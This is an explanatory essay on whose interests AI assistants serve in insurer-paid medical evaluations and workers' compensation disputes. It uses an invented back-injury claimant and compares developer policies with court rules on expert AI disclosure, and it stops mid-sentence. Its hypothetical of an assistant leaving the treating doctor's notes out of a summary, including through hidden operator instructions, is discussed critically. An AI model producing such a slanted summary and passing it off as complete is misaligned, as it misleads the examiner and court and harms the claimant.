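# Whose interests an AI assistant serves in contested medical evaluations

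## How contested medical evaluations work, and where AI is used in them

A contested medical evaluation is a doctor's opinion on an injury or illness that two parties dispute, usually because one may owe the other money. Insurers, employers and courts ask for these opinions in workers' compensation, motor accident claims, disability insurance and personal injury lawsuits. The best-known kind is the independent medical examination (IME). A doctor who does not treat the person sees them, generally once, and answers questions from whoever requested the examination, usually an insurer, an employer or the opposing side in a lawsuit. The side that hires and pays the doctor is the retaining party, and the person whose health is in question is the examinee. According to the American Medical Association's *Independent Medical Evaluation* (2024), many jurisdictions avoid the word "patient" because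 it could imply a doctor-patient relationship, which an IME does not create. In a file review, which is quicker, the doctor reads the records and never meets the examinee.

Generative AI, software that produces text on request, has spread through this work since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Adjusters, doctors and lawyers use it to review records and draft documents. Older predictive software helps them decide which claims to fight and how much to pay. It matters whose interests the software serves because these users want different things from the same medical opinion.

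### One back injury, from report to hearing

Joanne Pruitt, an invented claimant, is a 47-year-old order picker in an American warehouse. In March the brake on a pallet jack fails, she grabs at the load, and pain shoots through her lower back and down one leg. Four years earlier she had six weeks of physiotherapy for back pain, then no treatment until the accident.

Pruitt's employer reports her injury to its workers' compensation insurer, which assigns the claim to an adjuster, who pays the bills and decides what to dispute. The adjuster first has to accept or deny the claim. In California, insurers denied about 11 percent of claims for 2024 injuries at the first report, according to RAND economist Dworsky's *Access to Care and Medical Delivery in California Workers' Compensation* (2026). For specific injuries like Pruitt's, the median wait for a first medical visit was one day on accepted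 claims and five days on denied ones. For less specific conditions, including cumulative strain, occupational disease and mental illness, it was two days on accepted claims and 29 days on denied ones. Denied claims probably differ in other ways too, so the denial may not explain the whole gap.

Pruitt's insurer accepts her claim and will pay her treating doctor. Some states let the worker choose that doctor, while others leave the choice to the employer or its network. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reported that Colorado recently widened workers' choice. Pruitt's doctor finds a herniated disc pressing on a nerve, keeps her off work, and in July asks the insurer to authorise surgery.

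That request triggers a type of file review that insurers call utilization review, in which a reviewer paid by the insurer checks whether the treatment is medically necessary and fits published guidelines. California requires every employer to have such a programme. Dworsky found that most early requests there succeed, and that most of the denials workers appeal come more than 30 days after the injury. Pruitt's reviewer wants more physiotherapy first, and the insurer refuses the operation.

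According to the textbook chapter *The Independent File Review*, a file review usually covers only one or two disputed questions. The reviewer cannot assign an impairment rating, because professional standards require a history and a physical examination to do so. Reviewers can find against the payer. In one of the chapter's sample reports, an insurer asks whether a flu vaccination at work could have caused a nurse's swollen lymph node, and passes on an informal opinion from an infectious disease specialist. The reviewer replies that the specialist's reasoning makes no sense, cites two journal articles and finds for the nurse.

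By November Pruitt is still off work, and the insurer orders IME. Justia's *Independent Medical Examinations in Workers' Compensation Claims*, a legal guide for the public, notes that the insurer usually chooses the doctor as well as paying, which gives the doctor a reason to please a repeat customer. Pruitt can refuse to go, but in many jurisdictions a refusal is grounds for denying benefits. The adjuster sends the doctor her records with a cover letter that asks four questions:

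- Did the March accident cause the herniation, or was the disc already worn out? If work played no part, the insurer owes her nothing for it.
- Does she need the surgery? The answer decides whether the insurer pays for it.
- Can she work, and with what restrictions? Her weekly wage-replacement cheque depends on this.
- How much permanent impairment does she have? Doctors express this as a percentage, in many states by the method in the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, and the percentage feeds into any permanent award.

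The examiner concludes that the accident strained an already damaged back, that the strain has healed, and that the herniation predates the job. The examiner therefore finds that she can do light work and has no impairment from the accident. Her treating doctor says the accident caused the herniation and rates her impairment at 12 percent if she never has the operation. The insurer stops her weekly payments.

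Some states don't let the insurer choose the examiner. California uses Qualified Medical Evaluators, physicians whom the state certifies to assess injured workers (Heins, Mahler and colleagues, 2026, *Qualified Medical Evaluators and the Medical-Legal Process in California Workers' Compensation*). According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a state computer program randomly draws three names from the right specialty, near the worker's home, and the evaluator comes from that list. The evaluator also has to apportion any permanent disability among its causes. Feinberg and Richardson (2025), in *California Medical-Legal Quality Assurance Checklist*, tell evaluators to count earlier conditions whether or not they produced symptoms, so Pruitt's old physiotherapy notes could save the insurer money. Where accounts of the accident conflict, the evaluator should give the medical result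 under each version and let the judge decide which is true.

Pruitt contests the cut-off, and the dispute goes to a hearing. Beforehand, her lawyer questions the examiner under oath in a deposition. The lawyer asks how much of the examiner's income comes from insurers, and why the report dwells on six weeks of physiotherapy but passes over the years without treatment. This cross-examination is the main chance to test an opinion that Pruitt had no part in commissioning. The stakes are high because judges often find the IME doctor more persuasive than the treating doctor, according to Justia, which doubts that they should. Pruitt may also be able to get a second IME from a doctor she chooses.

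### Boards, courts and internal appeals

The judge at that hearing works for a workers' compensation board, an administrative body that handles only these claims, and there is no jury. Fault doesn't matter. In California, for example, a worker gets benefits for an injury that arises out of the job, whoever was to blame, according to the State Assembly's *AB 1293* analysis. In exchange, workers generally give up the right to sue their employer.

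Pruitt can still sue the maker of the pallet jack in an ordinary court, where she has to prove the maker liable and can claim for pain as well as lost wages. The rules on experts are stricter there. A testifying expert gives evidence, so the other side receives the expert's opinions in advance and can question the expert on them. A consulting expert advises one side privately and is normally not disclosed to the other side. Before trial, each side must hand over relevant material to the other, a stage called discovery. US law partly exempts work product, which is material a side prepares for the litigation, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness's weak points.

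In an internal appeal, an insurer reconsiders its own decision, often with a new file review that it also pays for. Suppose Pruitt also has a long-term disability policy and that insurer denies her claim. If the policy came through her job, federal law generally requires her to finish the internal appeal before she sues, and the court then looks mostly at the papers already in the insurer's file. A weak review during the appeal can therefore still hurt her case years later.

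Another sample report in *The Independent File Review* concerns an accountant with nerve damage who claimed disability benefits. Her insurer refused, approved the claim after several appeals, paid until 2013 and then stopped. A doctor working for the defence read her records, watched surveillance video and concluded, without examining her, that she could work full time. The doctor argued that medical evidence can show whether work would harm her and whether she is physically capable of it, but not whether she can tolerate her symptoms, which is a matter of motivation. Because her complaint was about endurance, this argument excluded most of her case from the medical evaluation.

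### Where the AI tools come in

AI tools now exist for almost every step that Pruitt's claim went through.

| Task | Who uses the tool | What it produces | Where it enters Pruitt's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and summarising records | Adjusters, file reviewers, examiners, lawyers on both sides | A chronology of diagnoses and treatment | Before almost every decision |
| Dictation and drafting | Treating doctors, examiners | Visit notes, sections of a report | After each appointment and after the IME |
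| Predicting length of disability | Adjusters, nurse case managers | An expected recovery path or a risk score | The first weeks |
| Flagging fraud | Insurers' investigators | An alert about a claim or a clinic | From the first report on |
| Valuing claims | Insurers, claimants' law firms | A likely settlement value, or odds of a lawsuit or a large award | Budgeting and settlement talks |
| Writing demand letters | Claimants' lawyers | A draft letter that sets out the injury and asks for a sum | Settlement talks over the pallet jack |

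A claims-handling algorithm is software that scores, prices or routes a claim, or recommends a decision on it. Much of this software is older than ChatGPT and works on structured data such as injury codes and payment histories. With language models, it can also use free text such as doctors' letters, call transcripts and adjusters' notes.

AI is most commonly used to write summaries, which people want because claim files are long and adjusters are short of time. *Artificial Intelligence in Workers' Compensation* (Savych and Thumula, 2025) reports, from interviews with 34 people in senior roles at insurers, state agencies, service companies, employers and worker advocacy groups, that a claim file can exceed 100,000 words. CWCI, a California research institute, found extra charges for record review on 43.3 percent of comprehensive evaluations under the state's 2021 fee schedule. In a survey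 that appears in Risk & Insurance's *From Automation to Augmentation*, 55 percent of adjusters said in 2026 that they had too many claims, up from 40 percent a year before. Files also pass among adjusters, nurses, medical providers, bill reviewers and lawyers, according to a consultancy's white paper in Insurance Journal's *Workers' Comp in an AI Era* (2026).

An AI-generated summary may influence a claims decision even when a person makes the decision. The industry usually says that the software gathers information and a person decides, as Jason Wheeler, sales chief at the claims company CorVel, told Ferreri (2026) in *3 Questions with CorVel's Jason Wheeler on AI, Future of Claims Work*. Mehrpoo (2026), in *When AI Influences Judgment in Workers' Compensation*, describes an adjuster who opens a file and sees a generated summary presenting treatment as consistent with expectations. The adjuster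 still reads the file and makes the decision, but now reads it as a routine case and may miss a slow change in reported pain or a contradiction between two work-status notes. The mechanism is plausible, though Mehrpoo's example illustrates the effect and doesn't measure it. In Pruitt's case, an accurate summary could open with either "prior history of low back pain" or "no back treatment in the years before the accident".

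Feinberg and Richardson tell California evaluators that they must review all the available records themselves and may not rely on a summary from a party or an earlier evaluator. They also suggest that evaluators who use AI name the program and state its purpose.

Vendors already market these tools to examiners. In August 2026 the software company Wisedocs ran a webinar, *The AI-Empowered IME*, with the editor of the impairment *Guides*, on getting "from records to defensible report". Wisedocs warned in its advertisement for the webinar that much of what vendors sell to physicians is overhyped or "quietly risky". A publication of the NAWCJ, the association of US workers' compensation judges, raises the question of how the legal requirements for a medical report apply when a doctor uses AI to review the records and write the report.

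The predictive tools are harder for an examinee to notice because their output may never appear in a report. Savych and Thumula describe models that check for risk factors for a long disability, including notes that mention depression or a lack of family support, and prompt the adjuster to bring in a nurse early. *AI In Workers Compensation* (Negrusa, 2025), a presentation from the same research institute, adds tools that assess readiness to return to work. An adjuster could use such a forecast to get Pruitt help in April, or to order an IME as soon as she is off work longer than predicted. Fraud tools compare documents, such as the description of an injury and the record of the worker's occupation, and also look for outliers among clinics, such as a doctor who certifies the maximum disability every time. Such a tool might well flag Pruitt if a hurried nurse wrote "lifting injury" and left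 out the failed brake.

Claimants' lawyers use AI too. PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) describes law firms using it to identify the cases most likely to bring a large jury award, and the Daily Herald's *Money Matters* (2026) covers firms that use it to clear backlogs of demand letters. Rabb's *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026) links the trend to higher payouts, though it ran in an insurance trade journal and opens with a defence lawyer's story. Claimants also consult chatbots directly, and lawyers complain in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* that clients get unrealistic ideas of what their claims are worth.

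Surveys of AI use measure different things, and most are a year or two old in a fast-moving field. In surveys collected by Savych and Thumula, 77 percent of insurance companies were at some stage of AI adoption in 2024, and 32 percent of 1,013 claims adjusters used AI at work in 2024–2025, as did 30 percent of lawyers in an American Bar Association survey. "Some stage of adoption" can mean very limited use. Only about 20 percent of the 152 insurers and managing agents in an AM Best survey called their own use advanced, according to Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (2026).

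Firmer numbers are available for health insurance, a neighbouring field. The *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, found that 70 percent of health insurers had AI in production for utilization management and related work, 70 percent for fraud detection and 62 percent for deciding claims. None of these surveys covered IME doctors.

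### Four answers

People give four answers when asked whose interests an AI assistant serves, or should serve, in these evaluations. The first is the retaining party, because the assistant works for the side that uses it, as a paralegal would, and the other side can use its own. The second is the court, because an expert whose duty to the court overrides any duty to the client cannot delegate part of the job to software that follows a different standard. The third is the examinee, because she has the most to lose and chose neither the examiner nor the software. The fourth is whoever buys and tunes the tool, because their contracts and targets shape its output before any doctor or lawyer uses it.

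## The view that the assistant should serve the side that uses it

If an assistant works only for the side that uses it, it has no duty to be fair to the other side. The argument for this view rests on how courts already expect to find the truth.

### The argument from adversarial procedure

In an adversarial system, each side gathers evidence, presents the version that favours it and attacks the other side's version. The judge decides between them and mostly doesn't investigate. Nobody has a better reason than Joanne Pruitt's lawyer to find the gaps in the IME report, or than the insurer's lawyer to find her old physiotherapy notes. The method works without either lawyer being balanced, as long as both are diligent and each has a chance to answer the other, chiefly through cross-examination.

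Lawyers and consulting experts are openly partisan. If Pruitt's lawyer pays a doctor to list everything wrong with her claim, few people would say the doctor owes the insurer a copy. If a person may do this job for one side, software presumably may too.

An assistant with divided loyalties would also do the job badly. Suppose the lawyer uploads the physiotherapy notes and asks for the hardest questions the insurer could put to Pruitt. The questions are useless if the assistant softens them for her sake, and the lawyer won't ask at all if the assistant might alert the insurer. (How far the law protects what a party types into the model is a separate matter.) The assistant is also poorly placed to act as referee, because it usually has only the documents that one side chose to upload. If it quietly favored the other side, nobody could cross-examine it about why.

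The last argument for this view is that insurers have more money to spend on help than claimants do. An insurer already has adjusters, nurses, doctors and lawyers, while a claimant without a lawyer has none of them. A cheap assistant that can explain a denial letter or put 600 pages of records in order may therefore add far more to her side than to the insurer's. It can only do that if it helps her make her case without first weighing what the insurer would prefer.

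### Claimants and employers with chatbots

Some tribunals already accept this kind of help. The New South Wales Civil and Administrative Tribunal (NCAT, 2026) tells parties that generative AI can help organise information, summarise material and prepare chronologies, which is much of what adjusters and examiners use it for.

It is much less clear whether it helps people win what they are owed. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) describes a British evidence review by the Cambridge academic Holli Sargeant. Sargeant analysed more than 3,800 queries from over 1,000 people to a legal tool running on GPT-4, and 70 percent contained no facts about the person's case. Someone who asks whether an insurer can stop benefits after an IME, without giving the state, the type of policy or the date of the letter, can only get a general answer. About a third of the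 queries asked what to do, and the answers to those depend even more on the facts. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one can ask for missing facts, so the 70 percent figure is better evidence of how people ask than of the answers they would get now. Sargeant also looked at 45 AI tools used in the justice system and found public evaluation data for only seven. On this evidence, the claim that cheap assistants narrow the gap between claimants and insurers is untested.

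In the best-documented workers' compensation case of a party relying on a chatbot, *Sentinel Community Services v Chesaites*, that party was the employer, which makes the case awkward for this debate. *The Chatbot Made Me Do It* (2026), by the Australian law firm Carter Newell, describes the dispute. Clark Chesaites claimed that bullying and harassment at Sentinel had caused her a psychological injury. Sentinel's insurer disputed the claim in July 2025, and two internal reviews did not change the outcome. In December she took the dispute to the New South Wales Personal Injury Commission. The Commission allowed Sentinel to take part separately from its insurer in March 2026, but Chesaites and the insurer settled in April. The Commission then made consent orders and cancelled the hearing.

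Sentinel's director, who had parted ways with the company's solicitors, then appealed against those orders in the company's name and without a lawyer. The insurer, which had not authorised the appeal, opposed it and found several errors in her submissions. To show that Sentinel had standing, meaning the right to bring the appeal, she had cited a section on the admissibility of injured workers' statements and a rule about serving documents. She had also relied on a federal insurance statute that doesn't apply to workers' compensation policies and given the wrong year for a court decision, though the legal point she took from the decision was "more or less correct". At the hearing she conceded that she had used generative AI for the appeal application and the submissions. She had told nobody.

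Since January 2026 the Commission's rules have required anyone who uses generative AI in submissions to verify, without using generative AI, that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate and relevant. Deputy President Searle held that these rules also bind people without lawyers. He was sceptical of the director's claim that she couldn't afford a lawyer, since two solicitors had acted for Sentinel at different times. The earlier one had apparently withdrawn after the insurer's lawyer argued persuasively that Sentinel had no standing. Searle remarked that Sentinel seemed to have had legal advice but "may not have liked it". He dismissed the appeal on jurisdictional grounds, found that the undisclosed use of AI had not affected the result, and gave only a warning.

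The case partly supports the partisan view, because an opponent had every reason to check the submissions and caught the errors. But the opponent paid for the checking, and Chesaites, who had already settled, faced an appeal against her settlement. Searle counted that kind of burden among the harms of inaccurate AI material. The case also weakens the comparison with a human helper. A solicitor who thinks an appeal is hopeless can withdraw, and one apparently did, but the director still got legal arguments for the conclusion she wanted from the chatbot. It is unclear whether the chatbot encouraged her or only wrote up her own ideas.

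### Whose instructions count, according to the developers

The companies that make the models have published their own answers, and for ordinary work these come close to the partisan view.

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version), the document Anthropic trains its Claude models on, names three "principals": Anthropic, operators and users. Operators are businesses that build products on Claude, such as a firm that sells record summaries to examiners. Users are the people who type into those products, such as the examiner. Anthropic generally ranks their instructions in that order, though not strictly. Claude should treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer" and follow even odd instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give the operator.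 When the operator and user want different things, Claude should lean toward the operator, unless that would mean, among other things, deceiving users in ways that damage their interests or "causing significant harm to third parties".

Pruitt is not a principal of the examiner's assistant. Claude's constitution (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, web edition) distinguishes the people Claude acts on behalf of from those whose interests it should only give weight to. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party "without representing their interests". An advocate could accept that. Pruitt is worse placed than the other negotiator because she appears only in the uploaded records, whereas the negotiator is in the conversation and can object. However, Anthropic's exception for significant harm is not limited to people in the conversation, and Anthropic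 ranks being ethical above being helpful.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Rules that only OpenAI sets are at the top. Defaults are below them, and users or developers could already override these in the previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Care, one of the new version's five values, covers people who give no instructions. It means the model should attend to the circumstances of those affected and follow relevant social and professional norms.

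OpenAI also explains why it wants this much deference. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The October text, which Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". This supports the partisan view up to a point. An assistant that decided on its own that Pruitt deserved her surgery, and slanted the examiner's summary in her favor, would be doing roughly what OpenAI fears. But the passage is mainly about paternalism toward the user, and it gives much less guidance for a case where respecting the user's wishes means someone else doesn't get an operation.

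Usage policies, the terms that customers accept, deal more directly with insurance, law and medicine. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 classed uses in all three fields, including insurance claims processing, as high-risk. For consumer-facing uses, it required a qualified professional to review the output and the business to disclose that AI had helped. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in these fields without human review. Neither policy would help Pruitt much, because her examiner is a qualified professional who reviews the summary and makes the decision, and a report written for an insurer may not count as consumer-facing.

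All of these texts describe what the companies want, and the models may behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

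### One instruction, given by two users

Suppose the examiner in Pruitt's case tells an assistant to summarise her records and leave out the treating doctor's notes.

If the summary is only a working paper, Claude could follow the instruction under Anthropic's text. The examiner may have an innocent reason for it, such as having already read those notes or wanting to look at the scans before seeing another doctor's opinion of them. Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer information the user would want, so Claude should probably mention that the notes contain the main case that the accident caused the herniation, and that a report that doesn't address them will look bad in cross-examination. Claude should not label the result a summary of all the records, because that would be false.

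Suppose the examiner adds that the summary is going to the insurer and is meant to hide the treating doctor's opinion. Pruitt's weekly payments and her operation may depend on it. That looks like significant harm to a third party, but Claude would have to judge whether it is, and someone could argue that the insurer has the notes anyway. If Claude declines, Anthropic wants it to say so rather than hand over a deliberately weak summary as if it were its best work.

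The answer is clearer if the instruction comes from the insurer. Suppose the insurer supplies the software and has put the omission into background instructions that the examiner can't see. The summary would then mislead the examiner, who might sign a report based on partial records. Anthropic's constitution rules out following an operator's instruction to withhold information from users in ways that damage their interests. It therefore protects the examiner from a slanted summary more clearly than it protects Pruitt, even though she is the one who could lose her benefits.

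Under the Model Spec, the examiner's instruction stands unless it crosses one of OpenAI's boundaries or the developer has restricted it. Professional norms weigh against the instruction, at least in California, where evaluators must review all the available records themselves. But Newsroom America describes the new guidance on social norms as a default, and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override principles set at the user level. A private working summary therefore seems fine. Passing off a partial summary as complete conflicts with the Spec's requirement that the model be honest about what it has done. OpenAI's guidance is least clear about an openly partial summary made to steer the insurer. The top-level rules cover breaking the law, so the answer might depend on whether local law requires the examiner to address every record.

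Suppose Pruitt's lawyer gives the same instruction for a letter demanding money from the maker of the pallet jack. One of the treating doctor's notes mentions her earlier back trouble, and the lawyer would rather not lead with it. Both companies' rankings apply as before, with the lawyer as the user and the manufacturer as the third party. But this request is much easier to grant, because readers of a demand letter know it is advocacy, and the manufacturer's lawyers can ask for the notes in discovery. The assistant still shouldn't write that Pruitt never had back pain, or help the lawyer hide records that the rules require her side to hand over.

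The lawyer's position gets worse if the same trimmed summary goes to a doctor who will testify for Pruitt and thinks it is complete. The lawyer is then doing what the insurer did with its background instructions. The next reader's belief about what the document is seems to matter more than which side the user is on.

### Unequal sides, and doctors who are called independent

One objection is that even if both sides have loyal assistants, the insurer's will accomplish more. An insurer can run software across thousands of files, adjust it to its own past claims and pay staff to check the output. A claimant on her own has a general chatbot and, if Sargeant's queries are typical, tends to leave important facts out of her questions.

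Defenders reply that the inequality is older than AI, and that neutral assistants would take help away from people who have no other help. Claimants' law firms buy commercial tools too. This is a decent argument for giving Pruitt a loyal assistant, but a weaker one for giving her insurer the same, unless the rule has to be the same for everybody. Perhaps it does, since a developer can't tell from a prompt which side deserves to win. In that case, much depends on whether cheap AI reduces that inequality in practice, which nobody seems to have measured.

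Cross-examination also comes late, if it comes at all. The insurer had refused Pruitt's surgery and stopped her payments before her lawyer questioned anyone under oath. She can contest those decisions, but only by pointing to faults she knows about. She can easily spot a missing set of notes if she sees the summary, but doing so is close to impossible when the summary stays in the insurer's system.

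The strongest objection is that if the examiner's assistant works like an advocate's, the insurer gets advocacy that people will read as a neutral medical opinion. People discount what a lawyer says because they know who is paying, but an IME doctor is called "independent" and often persuades the judge. The argument from adversarial procedure does not cover the examiner, because it depends on everyone knowing who is arguing for whom.

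One reply is that nobody experienced is fooled, since the insurer pays the doctor and the claimant's lawyer will ask about it. That may be true of judges and lawyers, but it supports dropping the word "independent" and hardly justifies adding another partisan to the process.

A better reply keeps the assistant loyal to the examiner but considers more carefully what the examiner needs. Anthropic tells Claude to look past the literal request to the user's final goals and to the unstated standards the work should meet. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* similarly asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address. An examiner's job is to give an opinion that takes account of all the evidence, so an assistant that served the examiner well would include the treating doctor's notes, or at least flag that they were missing. That works for a doctor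 who wants to do the job properly. But some doctors would rather please a repeat customer, and loyalty to the user can't settle whether the assistant should help them do that or do what the job requires.

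## The view that the assistant is bound by the expert's duty to the court

People who think the assistant answers to the court argue that a doctor who gives evidence works for the court, whoever pays the bill, so any software the doctor uses to form an opinion must also meet the court's standard. On this view, the examiner's wishes don't settle whose interests the assistant serves.

### From the doctor's duty to the doctor's software

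Rule 35.3 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern civil lawsuits in England and Wales, makes it the duty of experts "to help the court on matters within their expertise". Under the rule, this duty "overrides any obligation to the person from whom experts have received instructions" or who pays them. *Practice Direction No. 1 of 2015* (2015), issued by the High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland, has nearly the same wording for commercial cases.

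*Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published by the Academy of Experts, a professional body, lists what the English rules require of experts in practice. The opinion must be the expert's independent work, uninfluenced by the pressures of litigation. Experts must consider all the material facts, including those that count against their opinion, and must say when they have too little information to reach a firm view.

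The argument then runs as follows:

1. An expert who gives evidence owes the court an independent opinion that takes account of all the material facts.
2. Whatever shapes the opinion is part of what the expert asks the court to rely on.
3. An AI tool that selects, summarises or words the material can shape the opinion.
4. The tool's contribution therefore has to meet the same standard as the rest of the report, and the expert has to be able to explain and defend it.

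English courts already treat human helpers this way. The practice direction attached to Part 35 requires an expert to identify in the report anyone who carried out a test or examination the expert used, give that person's qualifications, and state whether the expert supervised. If a physiotherapist measured how far Joanne Pruitt can bend, an English court would learn who took the measurement. A program that picked 40 pages out of 600 for the doctor to read could easily have affected the opinion more than the physiotherapist did.

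The argument's claim that AI shapes the expert's opinion is the easiest part to dispute. A spell-checker doesn't shape it, and a search engine usually does so only slightly, though both may now use AI. If any use of AI counted, nearly every report would need a declaration, and readers would ignore the declarations. The view therefore needs a threshold for when AI use must be declared, and most of the rule-making so far has been about where to set it.

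The expert's duty to the court gives the software no duties of its own. A judge can criticise a doctor or discount a report, but has no authority over a program. In practice, the doctor may use the assistant only in ways that an independent expert could defend. If Pruitt's examiner reads only a summary that omits the treating doctor's notes, the examiner's opinion does not take account of all the material facts, and it is no excuse that the assistant did what its user asked.

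The duty also applies only to experts whom a party instructs for court proceedings, and the Academy's guidance excludes advisory experts. If Pruitt had been hurt in an English warehouse, she could have sued her employer, and the medical experts on both sides would have owed the duty. A doctor who writes a file review for an insurer's internal appeal doesn't owe it, though medical ethics may still require the doctor to be impartial.

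### Reliability in American courts

Federal judges in the United States rely more on a test of reliability than on a duty of independence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, as amended in December 2023, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the court or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The rule doesn't cover who pays the expert. The other side's lawyer raises that in cross-examination, and the jury decides how much it matters.

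A judge can reach some of the same conclusions about AI by applying Rule 702. If an AI summary left out the treating doctor's notes and the examiner read nothing else, Pruitt's lawyer could argue that the opinion lacks sufficient facts. An examiner who can't explain how a program got from the scans to a finding on causation will have trouble showing that the method is reliable. But Rule 702 would usually admit an opinion based on sound methods and a full record, even if the expert resolved every doubtful point in the insurer's favor.

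Pruitt may not get even that much protection. Rule 702 or a state equivalent would apply to her lawsuit over the pallet jack, but many workers' compensation boards don't follow the formal rules of evidence.

Some American judges also order people to disclose AI use. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, an English advisory body, collects examples. The federal court for northern Texas requires a notice on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI. In May 2025, José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, ordered filers to name the tool, mark the generated passages and certify that they had verified every citation. Both orders apply to lawyers and parties who file papers, and neither covers how a doctor formed an opinion.

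### An English declaration for experts

The Civil Justice Council decided in January 2025 to look at AI in court documents. Its project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, lists a working group of judges, lawyers, a digital specialist and a lay representative, with nobody appointed to speak for expert witnesses. The original remit covered lawyers' use of AI, including in experts' reports, and the group asked for experts' own use to be added.

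In its interim report of 17 February 2026, the group treated documents differently depending on whose words they contain. It proposed no new rule for lawyers' written arguments, so long as a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content, including by strengthening, diluting or rephrasing what the witness said.

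The group took an intermediate position on experts. It accepted that a report may properly contain AI-generated material if the expert identifies and explains it. It proposed that experts name the AI tools they used and explain every use except "administrative uses", meaning spelling and grammar correction, transcription, accessibility software, formatting help and similar functions that don't generate substantive content.

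This scheme accepts much of the case for a partisan assistant, since a lawyer can use AI as an advocate's tool without telling the court. But a doctor who uses the same software to write evidence has to account for it. The working group gave two reasons for including experts. Undisclosed use can put false material before the court, as had happened when an expert in the American case *Kohls v Ellison* submitted errors made by AI. It can also give one side's expert an advantage the other side doesn't know about.

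The group was less clear about medical records and other large bundles. It found it "difficult to see why" experts should necessarily disclose using AI to extract material from voluminous documents, which is what an examiner does with 600 pages of notes. But the list of administrative uses doesn't include extraction, so the proposed rule would apparently have required the examiner to explain it anyway.

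The consultation closed in April. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reported that respondents largely agreed that existing professional rules were enough for lawyers' documents but disagreed about witness statements. The group was moving toward "proportionate transparency" for expert evidence. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggested that this direction should reassure insurers and lawyers who are adopting AI. Insurers have some reason to be reassured, since the proposals cover documents written for a court and not an insurer's earlier use of AI on the claim.

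The final report followed at the end of October 2026, with 15 recommendations. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, experts would have to make a specific declaration when AI has "generated or influenced the substantive content" of a report. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) gives the purpose as letting opposing parties and the court scrutinise and test the evidence effectively. The group also wants good practice guidelines on AI in the official guidance on instructing experts, which dates from 2014, according to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI).

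Most of the other recommendations relevant to contested evaluations concern people other than the expert. Witnesses of fact, such as Pruitt or her supervisor, would declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. A new practice direction would set out lawyers' responsibility for accuracy and the sanctions for misuse, and lawyers' regulators would consider joint guidance. The group asked for urgent work on people without lawyers, who were outside its remit. It rejected a general declaration for lawyers' documents. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the group also declined to make parties apply for permission to use AI. The recommendations are not binding until the Civil Procedure Rule Committee writes them into the rules.

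Between February and October, the trigger changed from any non-administrative use of AI to AI's effect on the substance. The new trigger is more sensible in principle, because a ten-minute query can change an opinion in a way that a week of formatting can't, but it is harder to apply. In Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers complain that routine preparation and research could count as "influencing" a witness statement, and the same word now appears in the test for experts.

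Suppose Pruitt's examiner reads an AI summary that opens with "prior history of low back pain", then reads all the records and concludes that the herniation is old. The examiner may believe that the summary had no influence, and so not declare it. That belief could be wrong, since people often misjudge what influenced them.

In a November speech at a London conference for expert witnesses, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, the working group's deputy chair, told experts not to wait for the rule (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). She expected the declaration to include the expert's methodology and a confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose. It would name the tool only in exceptional cases, a retreat from the February proposal. In February the group had worried that naming the tool in a lawyer's document might seem to shift responsibility to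 the tool. She advised experts to tell their instructing solicitors about any planned use of AI, even if their instructions didn't mention it, and warned that experts who fail to disclose could face searching questions in cross-examination. She worried more that experts would lose their independent judgment through "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

Judges can already act on that worry without a new rule. In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family court case, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and an addendum. The judge could not give the evidence considerable weight after finding that AI had influenced a significant part of the work. Although the case concerned child protection, the same reasoning would apply to an examiner in a back injury case who couldn't show which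 opinions were their own.

### Permission and risk tiers

The Supreme Court of New South Wales is stricter. Its practice note on generative AI, SC Gen 23, bars experts from using it to draft all or part of a report without the court's leave. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, contrasted the two approaches in a June 2026 speech that EWI summarised. Requiring leave lets a judge decide before the software has influenced anything. But a doctor who wants help with even one paragraph must apply, which is a lot of procedure for a routine injury claim. The requirement also works only if doctors apply, and a doctor prepared to sign a false declaration would probably not do that either.

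Courts elsewhere have mostly allowed AI and stressed responsibility for it:

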